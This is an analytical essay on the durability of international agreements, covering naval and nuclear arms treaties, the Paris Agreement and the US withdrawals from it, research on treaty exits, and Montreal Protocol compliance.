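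Japan's growing power only partly explains why it left the Washington Naval Treaty. Its economy had grown quickly, it had seized Manchuria in 1931, and it had built nearly all the ships it was allowed while the United States had not. But in March 1934 Congress authorized the navy to build up to the treaty limits, so Japan's advantage was about to shrink. Without a treaty, Japan could expect to do worse still. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Isoroku Yamamoto, a future admiral who had served in Washington, thought the United States could outbuild Japan by more than the treaty's ratio of 5 to 3. The treaty held the United States back more than it did Japan. In 1940 Congress authorized about 1.3 million tons of new warships, four times Japan's old limit for capital ships.

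In the first example, the rising state leaves because it would do better without the agreement, but Japan probably did worse by leaving. Its navy's leaders may have misjudged the race, valued equal status more than a safer balance, or cared most about their position at home. The evidence doesn't separate these explanations well, but each fits the events better than the idea that Japan had become strong enough to gain from a naval race.

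Both treaties had procedures for changed circumstances. Under the Washington treaty, a power that thought its security had changed could call a conference, but any amendment needed everyone's agreement. The London treaty went further. If a country outside the three-power limits built ships that threatened a member, that member could raise its own tonnage, and the other two could raise theirs in proportion. This let members respond to an outside country's naval buildup without ending the treaty, but it kept the ratio among the members, which Japan wanted to change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the Washington treaty and several later agreements as possible models, and found that they mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early, and that they set no conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is met.

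### The INF Treaty and the missiles it did not cover

The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. They also inspected each other's sites until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. The treaty let a country test a sea-launched or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. In November 2018 the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said Russia had used this exception to disguise its tests, first firing the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then firing the same missile over shorter distances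 from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. American officials dated the first flight tests to 2008 and said Russia had deployed several battalions by the end of 2018. The other NATO members backed the finding, although the public evidence was thin.

Russia first denied that any such missile existed. It later acknowledged the 9M729 but gave its maximum range as 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it put a launch canister on display near Moscow. American officials did not attend, saying that displaying the missile could not prove its range.

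Russia also accused the United States of breaches. It said that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, that some target missiles used in American tests had forbidden ranges, and that armed drones were in effect land-based cruise missiles. The first charge was the most serious, because American ships fire Tomahawks from the same family of launcher. The United States answered that the launchers in Romania lacked the equipment and software to do so. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk on land from a launcher of that family, which it said differed from the one in Romania. The test showed that such a launcher could be adapted to fire Tomahawks from land, but not that the United States had adapted one while the treaty was in force.

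Other countries were building the missiles that Russia and the United States had given up under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In 2007 President Putin said Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless others joined, and the two governments appealed for new members at the United Nations that October. None of the countries with large forces of such missiles joined. The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China had more than 1,250 land-based missiles in the range the treaty had banned, while the United States had none.

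China would have lost most of its missile force by joining the treaty and gained little, since it already benefited from American restraint without being bound itself. The balance between Russia and the United States had not shifted much, but both had a growing reason to want the treaty changed, because China's growth had made it less valuable to them.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing both Russia and China. The formal notice of 2 February 2019 cited only Russia's breach and invoked a supreme-interests clause much like the one in the ABM Treaty. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

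The evidence that Russia's breach was the main cause of the US withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty includes five years of American complaints and the weakness of a treaty that only one side was keeping. But the United States could have answered the breach with missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed, and preserved its legal case against Russia. Its later behaviour suggests that China also mattered a good deal. The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to put ground-launched missiles that it had banned in Asia, and in April 2024 the US Army sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. The breach gave Washington a reason to leave that its European allies would accept, which a complaint about China alone would not have done. It is hard to say whether the breach or concern about China would have been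 enough by itself.

### New START after the inspections stopped

New START capped deployed warheads, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and required the United States and Russia to regularly exchange data on where their missiles and bombers were. The two governments carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

Inspections under New START never resumed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach. On 21 February Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained that Washington was seeking Russia's strategic defeat while asking to inspect its nuclear sites, and that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help. The treaty had no suspension clause. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded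 by withholding its own data and notifications.

Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, and American officials saw no sign of a large breach. In the last full exchange, dated September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. By suspending the checks, Russia could protest American support for Ukraine without paying for a build-up. But each side also knew less about the other every year, because satellites can be used to count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile.

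New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had already used in 2021, so keeping its limits beyond February 2026 required a new treaty or an informal promise. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the United States had not formally answered when the treaty expired, and by August 2026 it was declining to hold talks.

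China is one reason a replacement is hard to write. Suppose the United States decides it needs 1,550 warheads for Russia and 500 more for China. Russia would want 2,050 as well, and China, whose stockpile only recently passed 600, would see the gap widen. An equal limit for all three would require deep American and Russian cuts or allow China to more than double its arsenal. Unequal limits would require China to accept a lower rank, as Japan did in 1922. China has refused to join talks until the United States and Russia reduce their forces much further, and Russia says any wider treaty should also count British and French weapons.

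American experts disagree about whether the growth of China's nuclear arsenal requires a larger American one. A bipartisan commission appointed by Congress concluded in 2023 that the planned American force would not be enough to deter two rivals of similar strength. Its critics reply that deterrence depends on how many warheads would survive an attack, and that American submarines at sea already carry hundreds that neither rival could expect to destroy. If the critics are right, the United States could have accepted Putin's offer for a year at little risk.

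The United States and Russia could each exceed the old limits most quickly by loading stored warheads onto missiles they already have. The United States could start with its submarines and bombers within months, while its land-based missiles would take years. Russia could also add warheads to its heavier missiles. Without inspections, each government has to judge from satellites and spies whether the other has begun.

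## Can the Paris Agreement survive the withdrawal of a major power?

The ABM and INF treaties ended when the United States left them. The United States has also left the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015 to replace Kyoto's approach to climate change, twice, but the agreement still has 194 parties. It requires much less of its parties than those treaties did. Each party must have a climate target, but it chooses the target itself and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement can therefore keep nearly all its members without restraining them much.

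### How pledge and review works

The parties agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. They set up a repeating cycle that diplomats call pledge and review, instead of dividing the necessary emissions cuts among themselves. Most parts of the cycle respond to problems with the Kyoto Protocol.

The cycle starts with a national plan, officially a "nationally determined contribution". Every party, rich or poor, has to file one but decides what to put in it. Kyoto had exempted developing countries, which was a main reason the US Senate, and later Japan, objected to it. Developing countries could accept the Paris system because they would set their own targets.

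A party to the Paris Agreement must file a plan and take measures at home towards it, but has no legal duty to reach its target. This also suited American politics, because new binding limits would have made it much harder to justify joining without a Senate vote. According to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), Presidents Obama and Biden justified doing so by relying on the Senate's unanimous approval of the 1992 climate convention. On the last day of the negotiations, American lawyers noticed the word "shall" in a sentence about rich countries' targets, and the French hosts changed it to "should".

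The agreement entered into force in November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption. This required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions. China and the United States produced about 38% between them, so the other countries could have reached the threshold without them. No government could therefore hold out for favours, as Russia had done with Kyoto.

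Parties to the Paris Agreement submit new plans every five years, and each plan must go further than the last. A government files its plan with the UN climate secretariat, and no other government has to approve it. By contrast, Kyoto's second round of limits required an amendment that took eight years to enter into force.

Every two years, parties also report their emissions and progress, and outside experts review the reports. Poorer countries get some leeway. Kyoto's strict reporting applied only to countries with emissions limits, so it provided little information about the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. By late 2026, 137 parties had filed at least one of the new reports, covering about 85% of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

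Every five years the parties hold a global stocktake, in which they compare their combined progress with the temperature goal. They finished the first in Dubai in 2023, and the next is due in 2028. Each stocktake is timed to inform the next round of plans. The stocktake does not grade individual countries, so a government can agree that the world is doing too little and still maintain that its own plan is adequate.

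A compliance committee deals with parties that neglect these duties. It must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", whereas Kyoto's committee could cut a country's next emissions allowance, a penalty Canada avoided by withdrawing. When a party has not filed a plan or a report, the Paris committee can ask why, help the party draw up a schedule, and publish a finding that it failed to file. The committee cannot judge whether the plan is ambitious enough or whether the country met its target.

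Under Article 28, a party can give notice of withdrawal once the agreement has been in force for that party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. Kyoto's rule is almost the same, but a party gains less by leaving Paris. In the ten-state example used for Kyoto, a fourth member that broke its promise ended up with −8 if it stayed in the treaty and was fined, and 12 if it left. Paris has no fine, so the member gets 12 either way, and a government that only wants to emit more has no need to leave.

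### Two exits and one return

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but Article 28 prevented him from giving notice until 4 November 2019. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, which he lost. President Biden accepted the agreement again on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside it.

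Trump ordered a new withdrawal immediately on returning to office in January 2025. *United States of America* (2025), the United Nations' formal notice, dates the notification to 27 January 2025 and the exit to 27 January 2026. Leaving took a year, compared with 41 months from the announcement in his first term, because the three years a country must wait after joining before it can give notice had already passed since the US rejoined under Biden. A president who rejoined in early 2029 would give the agreement little more protection, since the waiting period is shorter than a presidential term. A successor could give notice in January 2033 and leave a year later.

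The largest burden on the United States under the Paris Agreement was an emissions target it had set for itself, although the Trump administration says that international climate agreements put unfair burdens on Americans. Biden had pledged to cut emissions by 61% to 66% from their 2005 level by 2035, and the country had achieved a cut of only 17%, according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). Trump could have ignored that pledge or filed a weaker one without penalty. Withdrawing ended the duty to report under Paris, but otherwise it mainly sent a message to voters and other governments.

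On 7 January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the 1992 convention on which Paris depends. Leaving the convention may matter more than leaving Paris. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records a notice of withdrawal on 27 February 2026 that takes effect on 27 February 2027. Until then the United States is still a party to the convention, although it already stays away from the annual conferences. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) reported that the administration also skipped the emissions inventory that the convention requires each year. No other country has left the convention.

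Freedman and colleagues call it a legal grey area whether a president can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty without asking Congress. Courts may never settle the question, just as they did not settle it for the ABM Treaty.

The United States needed only Biden's signature and a thirty-day wait to rejoin the Paris Agreement in 2021. Its exit from the convention could make returning much harder, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. Sengupta reports in *What is the UNFCCC and why is the US pulling out?* that experts disagree about how a future president could rejoin the convention. Some think the Senate's approval in 1992 would still be enough. Others think two thirds of the Senate would have to approve it again, so 34 senators could keep the country out.

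### Members and their plans

No other government appears to have followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. That is weak evidence that the agreement is working, because a government that wants to do less can stay in and file an unambitious plan. Better evidence is whether the remaining governments keep filing plans and what those plans contain.

The latest round of plans, most of which run to 2035, was due in February 2025, and about 95% of parties missed the deadline. By the end of September only 64 had filed, covering about 30% of global emissions. The number reached 113 by 9 November 2025 and 154 by 31 August 2026. Those 154 parties filed 127 plans, since the European Union files one for itself and its 27 members. At least 41 parties filed after the US had given notice, some of them after its exit took effect.

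The 154 parties that had filed climate plans by August produce 71% of the world's emissions, according to The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). The United States, which emits a little over a tenth, is the largest emitter without a plan in force. Nearly a fifth comes from international transport and the 40 or so parties that had not filed, so some of those parties must be large emitters too.

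A country can easily satisfy the rule that each plan must go beyond the last without cutting emissions any faster. Suppose its emissions were 100 in 2020 and it pledged to reach 90 by 2030. If it then pledges 85 by 2035, the target is lower but the yearly cut is still 1. The pattern is similar worldwide. In *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, the International Energy Agency found that the new plans imply no faster yearly cuts than the old ones did.

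Some plans require even less. China promised to cut its emissions by at least 7% by 2035, which analysts think it can easily do. Russia and Turkey filed targets that appear weaker than what their existing policies would achieve. *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by the Dutch environmental agency PBL, compares the new plans with several ways of dividing the necessary cuts fairly among countries. Only five plans were in line with 1.5°C under any of these methods. Almost all were in line with 2°C under at least one, but this test is generous because a country can usually find some definition of fairness that suits it.

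### Promised and actual cuts

The United Nations Environment Programme estimates each year how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments keep their promises, and how much if they only continue their current policies. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, does the same.

| Estimate | Current policies | Pledges for 2030 and 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
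| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

The two UNEP estimates were closer together in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because of the American exit, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculation with projections of current American policy. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that governments had started to keep their promises. When a country with a large unkept promise leaves, the remaining members' record looks better even if none of them has changed anything.

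The estimate based on pledges also worsened, partly because of this change and partly because UNEP revised its figures for past emissions. In its 2025 report, UNEP had expected the American withdrawal to add about 0.1°C. A separate UN count in October 2026 found that the plans filed so far would cut global emissions by 6% between 2019 and 2035, or by 9% if poorer countries also met the targets they had made conditional on, for example, foreign aid. Staying below 2°C would take a cut of about 37%.

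Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) describes overall progress as stalled for five years. Its estimate of warming under current policies was 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, dipped to 2.6°C in 2025 and is now back at 2.7°C, so the stall began while the United States was still a member. If governments also met their long-term goals, mostly for net-zero emissions around 2050, both UNEP and Climate Action Tracker would expect about 2.1°C. Few governments have the policies to meet those goals.

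Emissions in 2025 give some idea of whether other countries are copying the United States. The world total was 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, 70% of the combined increase among countries where emissions grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reported that emissions also rose in China and Indonesia but fell in India, Russia and the European Union. So there was no general retreat in the first year after the American notice. However, one year is weak evidence, and the American increase was only about 0.2% of the world total.

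### Who pays

Developing countries made many of their promises on the understanding that richer ones would help to pay. Obama and Biden together pledged $6 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate projects in developing countries. Vasilopoulos reports in *United States Moves to Withdraw from UN Climate Treaty* that the United States has given about $2 billion. The fund will not receive the other $4 billion. The United States normally pays about 20% of the UN climate secretariat's core budget. When it stopped paying in 2025, the businessman Michael Bloomberg filled the gap.

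A rich donor can help fund an office of about 450 staff, but can't cover a government's share of international climate aid. In 2024 rich countries set a goal of providing $300 billion a year by 2035, which developing countries called too low. Without American money, the other donors will have to pay more or miss the goal. A year later in Brazil, governments agreed to triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035, but they still haven't agreed on the starting figure. Starting from $30 billion would mean a target of $90 billion, while starting from $40 billion would mean $120 billion, so the promise is hard to enforce or even to measure.

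Total spending on climate measures looks healthier, averaging $1.9 trillion a year in 2023 and 2024, 32% more than in the previous two years. But those figures end before Trump's second term, so they can't show the effect of the withdrawal. Private investment, including household purchases of electric cars and heat pumps, drove most of the growth. Clean energy may continue to attract money while adaptation loses it, because investors can earn a return on a solar farm but few will pay for a sea wall in a poor country.

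### No pact in Antalya

The annual conference of the convention's members, COP31, opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. The United States sent no delegation for the second year in a row, though 18 members of the House of Representatives came separately and argued for rejoining the Paris Agreement. The talks ran almost 50 hours past their deadline and ended on 22 November without the Antalya Pact, a general political statement meant to sum up the conference.

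The pact failed over fossil fuels. At the 2023 conference in Dubai, governments had agreed to "transition away" from them. The last Antalya draft did not mention fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it. Panama's environment minister said the talks were being "held hostage by petroleum producers", according to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*.

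Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, a group that supports developing countries' positions in these negotiations. They say the EU threatened to walk out and claimed that 130 countries backed its demand, although groups with more than 100 developing countries did not. They add that many of those countries were ready to accept the pact despite their own complaints about money. They rely on unnamed sources for what happened in private meetings, so outsiders can't check those details.

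The two sides mostly agree on what happened. Conference decisions need consensus, and one large group refused a text that left out fossil fuels while another refused a text that included them. The EU could say it wanted governments to repeat something they had all accepted in Dubai. Its opponents could say the EU also wanted the pact to endorse a roadmap for phasing out fossil fuels, a voluntary Brazilian project that the previous conference had declined to adopt.

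The conference still adopted 46 decisions, according to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper. Governments moved a fund for adaptation projects from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, extended a programme to help workers and communities through the energy transition, and agreed on rules for carbon markets. But they failed to renew their work programme on cutting emissions or to agree on guidance for national plans, the subjects closest to the agreement's main purpose, and put both off to the 2027 conference in Addis Ababa. The president of the World Resources Institute, a research group, called the outcome "a failure of political leadership, not a failure of the Paris Agreement", according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*. The agreement continued to function, but its members could not agree to use it for more ambitious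 cuts.

An American delegation probably would not have saved the pact. The Trump administration promotes coal, oil and gas, and would probably have sided with the exporters. A more sympathetic American government might have helped, since the United States and China led much of the diplomacy that produced the Paris Agreement.

### What happened after other American withdrawals

In *After Exit* (2021), the political scientist Heinkelmann-Wild collected 115 cases between 1945 and 2020 in which the United States abandoned an agreement or organization with at least three members. The cases include formal exits, refusals to ratify a signed treaty, and complete cuts in funding. He counted an institution as having held if it kept its members, their public commitment and its regular meetings over the following ten years, or for as long as the data allowed. If any of these declined, he counted the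 institution as decayed.

About two thirds of the institutions held, including 80% of organizations and 55% of agreements. Heinkelmann-Wild found that institutions were more likely to hold if other powerful states were members, if they had authority of their own, such as precise rules and an independent staff, or if they dealt with human rights. They were less likely to hold if the United States was essential to solving the problem or actively worked against them.

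In his statistical model, each additional powerful member raises the odds that an institution will hold by about 20%, but the odds fall by about 88% if the United States remains important to the problem or works against the institution. He estimates that an institution would need roughly 12 more powerful members to make up for that. The estimate is rough, since a simpler version of the model gives 17.

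The Paris Agreement has strengths and weaknesses on this list. The other 18 countries in the G20, a group of large economies, are all still members. The agreement also has detailed reporting rules and a permanent secretariat, but no power to enforce targets. Heinkelmann-Wild cites carbon emissions as a problem in which the United States still matters after it leaves. He also warns that a departing power may pressure the remaining members. In October 2025, after American threats of tariffs and visa restrictions, members of the UN's shipping agency postponed a decision on charging ships for their emissions.

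Heinkelmann-Wild observed that governments even deepened the Paris rules after the first Trump administration withdrew its support. But he did not measure whether institutions achieved their purpose, and an agreement can easily keep its members and meetings if it requires little of its members. The Kyoto Protocol also gained members and held regular meetings for years after the United States rejected it. The US exit he could study was also unusually short.

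His theory depends on other powers being willing to lead, and the most likely candidates are the European Union and China. The EU has kept its target, its emissions are falling, and in 2026 it began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement. Tariffs like this were one remedy for the free-riding that weakened Kyoto. But the EU's charge depends on how a product was made, not on whether the country that made it belongs to Paris, so it doesn't punish withdrawal. It has also lost the EU some goodwill, and developing countries complained about it in Antalya.

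China can lead differently, by selling the equipment that makes emissions cuts cheaper. During COP31, Turkey signed a renewable energy memorandum with China worth about $15 billion. But China's own target is weak, and it has not offered to replace American contributions. It also belongs to the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that opposed the European demand on fossil fuels. Europe and China, the two powers best placed to replace the United States, therefore disagreed on the main question of the conference.

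### Does the agreement last because it demands little?

Paris no longer restrains the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, so to that extent it has already collapsed. The other members may have stayed because it hardly restrains them either. A government can file late, repeat its existing policy as a pledge and miss its target, and lose only some reputation. A stricter agreement might have lost Russia, Turkey and several oil producers. On this view, the agreement's long list of members shows only that it requires little of them, as Barrett said of the 1992 convention.

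Defenders of the agreement reply that it works by repetition and does not need strict obligations. Every five years each government has to publish a plan, which gives officials a reason to prepare policies and gives critics commitments to hold the government to. About 90% of the parties that filed new plans said that the first stocktake had informed them, although governments have an obvious reason to say so. UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

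Cheaper technology may matter even more. Since 2015 the world's renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected, and solar power seven times faster. A change to the Kyoto example shows how falling costs could make an agreement stable. In that example, ten states each pay 10 to cut emissions, and each cut is worth 4 to every state. Now suppose each state's cost falls by 1 for every other state that cuts, because a bigger market makes the equipment cheaper.

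A state that cuts alone still loses 6, so no state wants to start. But if all ten cut, each pays only 1 for a cut that is worth 4 to it, and none wants to stop. If two leave, the other eight pay 3 each and still prefer to continue. If four leave, the other six pay 5 each and start to give up. In this version, states need an agreement to get enough of them started, but the agreement can then survive a few withdrawals. A state that leaves also gives up a gain of 3, which is roughly what European and UN officials mean when they say that the United States is hurting its own economy.

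The record since 2015 is consistent with this reply. Before Paris, forecasters expected more than 4°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.6°C to 2.8°C now. Annual emissions growth averaged 1.7% between 1990 and 2015 and has averaged 0.8% since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). But the older forecasts may have been too high. And much of the fall in the price of solar panels came from German subsidies and Chinese factories that predate the agreement. Researchers could compare Kyoto's participants with similar countries that had no targets, but they can't easily do that for Paris because almost every country joined.

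The reply also applies better to some emissions than to others. Solar panels and electric cars can pay for themselves, and countries may keep buying them whether or not the Paris Agreement exists. But UNEP now considers it too late to avoid passing 1.5°C. To bring warming back down to that level by 2100, the world would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently, which is about eight years of emissions at the 2024 rate. A country that does this earns nothing from it unless someone else agrees to pay. Removal therefore has the free-riding problem that Kyoto failed to solve, and Paris lets each government decide how much to remove.

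## Do agreements that survive have the same weaknesses?

Every agreement described so far has failed or, like Paris, no longer restrains a major member. These cases alone can't show why agreements fail. For instance, every treaty that the United States left had a withdrawal clause, but so do many treaties that nobody has left. A weakness helps explain failure only if it is less common among agreements that lasted.

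### How often states leave treaties

Counts of treaty exits differ widely. Helfer found 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found 1,430 withdrawals and 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010, but counted only 572 of the withdrawals as unilateral exits, in which a state left on its own while others stayed bound. It excluded coordinated changes, such as the move from the old trade agreement to the WTO, and automatic exits. For example, a state that ratifies the international labour convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves nine older agreements.

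Bang-Jensen's doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, has the largest total, over 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. It covers a longer period and draws on all publicly registered treaties, which may include those between two states. Helfer left out two-party treaties and noted that states end them far more often.

Exit is uncommon by any of these counts. Helfer's figures imply about five exits per hundred ratifications, and Schmidt's imply fewer than one unilateral exit per hundred. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost a member by 2004. The share was 14% for treaties from the first five years after the war, which had had the most time to become outdated.

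Exits have not become more common recently either, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), which counts 387 withdrawals from international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year. The paper estimates that about 90% of threats to withdraw are not carried out. It also finds that declining states are more likely to leave, because a state that expects to be weaker later has reason to press its demands now, while a rising state can wait. Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty fits this pattern, since its navy was about to lose ground to American shipbuilding when it gave notice.

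Many exits from treaties are not failures. Bang-Jensen studied early labour conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting women, and found that countries with stronger women's rights were more likely to leave. The countries that leave treaties most often include Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all heavily involved in international cooperation.

Records of treaty exits miss many failures. The Soviet Union never gave notice of withdrawal from the Biological Weapons Convention, so a count of exits shows that treaty as intact. Helfer and Schmidt exclude two-party treaties, which leaves out the ABM, INF and New START treaties. Their datasets also begin after Japan's notice of 1934 and end before Canada's of 2011. They are therefore a better guide to how ordinary treaties age than to why major powers abandon limits they had agreed to.

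### What one exit does to the others

Schmidt also tested whether leaving a treaty harms a state afterwards, using the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave. For each case, Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar states that had never joined the treaty, counting how many of the departing state's other existing treaties each state ratified. Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties relative to the comparison group. For an average treaty with 25 members, this means about 339 ratifications instead of 368.

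States outside the treaty did not react, even though exits are public. Schmidt concludes that leaving a treaty damages a state's relations with the partners it affects, but does not give the state a general reputation for breaking commitments. Major powers' relations suffered too. The damage can also fade. After France left an agreement on NATO forces in 1966, its allies joined fewer treaties with it for several years, but the effect had disappeared by 1972.

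A quarrel could cause both an exit and the reduced cooperation that follows. Schmidt found no general drop in cooperation before exits, which counts against this explanation, but former partners may have begun cooperating less before some exits from environmental and human rights treaties. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the result is weak evidence about arms control. A 7.9% drop in treaty-making would probably not have stopped the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty.

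The evidence on whether one exit leads to others is mixed. Schmidt calls exits contagious, citing earlier work by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, and excludes later exits from the main analysis for that reason. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas now say that contagion is not the norm, and that exits cluster mainly when world politics or a country's own politics changes. Both claims can be true, because one exit may raise the chance of another and still leave it so small that most exits have no imitators.

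In an earlier study, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) examined 532 organizations, of which 136 died. They found no significant increase in the risk of death when a member left, or even when several did. But their estimate implies that the exit of a founding member multiplied the risk of death in the following year by about five, although the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 to 20.

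They also found that organizations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. They suggest that the remaining members may reform the organization or work together more closely, and that powerful states often return. This finding is weaker than it looks, because only about 0.7% of organizations die each year. Even if exits made no difference, we would expect less than one death in the year after roughly 100 such exits. The model's extreme estimate probably means that no organization died in the year after a powerful member left. They report mostly similar results over longer periods, but five of the 51 organizations that lost a powerful member eventually died.

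A founder may also leave because an organization is already failing. The International Tin Council existed to keep tin prices up. The United States and Brazil declined to renew their membership in 1982, when demand was falling and producers outside the council were adding to supply. The council ended in 1990, and would probably have struggled even if the two countries had stayed. But sometimes a single member is essential. Australia produced about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced that it would leave the producers' association in 1991. The association then lost other important members and dissolved.

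### Treaties that nobody fought over

*The Breakdown of International Treaties* (Nzelibe, 2018) argues that treaties that pass easily at home tend to be less durable than those that were contested. When business groups and others fight over a treaty before it is ratified, the winners are organized and ready to defend it later. A treaty that passes without a fight lacks these defenders. Its costs may also be hard to foresee, so opponents organize only when a court or tribunal first rules against their government.

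Nzelibe contrasts trade agreements, which passed after long fights between exporters and protected industries, with investment treaties and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The latter two attracted little opposition at first, but several governments later left or renegotiated them. Trade agreements also let members retaliate against members that cheat, so interest groups may not be the main reason they lasted. Trade has become a weaker example of lasting agreements since 2018, because the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing new cases in December 2019.

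Senate votes on the agreements compared here fit the argument only partly. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2 and the INF Treaty 93 to 5, and later presidents left both. It approved New START 71 to 26 after a hard fight, and the United States stayed in until the treaty expired. But it approved the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, 83 to 0, and that agreement has outlasted all three. A Senate vote is also a crude measure of consensus in Nzelibe's sense, which is mainly a lack of conflict among domestic interest groups.

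### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to phase down chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The first version required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later changes banned CFCs in rich countries from 1996 and in developing ones from 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and none has left.

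The Montreal Protocol faced the same free-riding problem as Kyoto and dealt with it mainly by restricting trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped importing some products that contained them. Barrett credits these measures with making membership nearly universal.

The ten-state example used for Kyoto shows how a trade ban can do this. Cutting emissions costs a state 10 and gives every state 4, so a member of a ten-state treaty gains 30 but could get 36 by leaving. Suppose an outsider loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. A state that leaves the ten-member treaty then gets 36 − 9 = 27, so it stays. The ban works only once enough states have joined. An outsider facing six members gets 18 whether it joins or not, but an outsider facing seven gets 22 by joining and 21 by staying out. The protocol had its own threshold and could enter into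 force only after countries responsible for two thirds of the world's use had ratified it.

In 1990 the members also created a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch to other chemicals, and it has since provided over $4 billion. China and India joined only after governments had agreed on the fund.

Rich countries had less reason to resist limits on CFCs than they later had to resist limits on carbon. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986 and was developing substitutes to sell. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it over $1.3 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. In Barrett's model of Kyoto, by contrast, a state that cuts emissions alone ends up worse off.

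Some members, or at least some of their companies, still cheated. The ban on making CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, became worldwide in 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. The team estimated from air samples taken at remote stations that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012.

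Investigators from a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. Measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that roughly half the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. Between 2018 and 2019, global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly their level before the increase.

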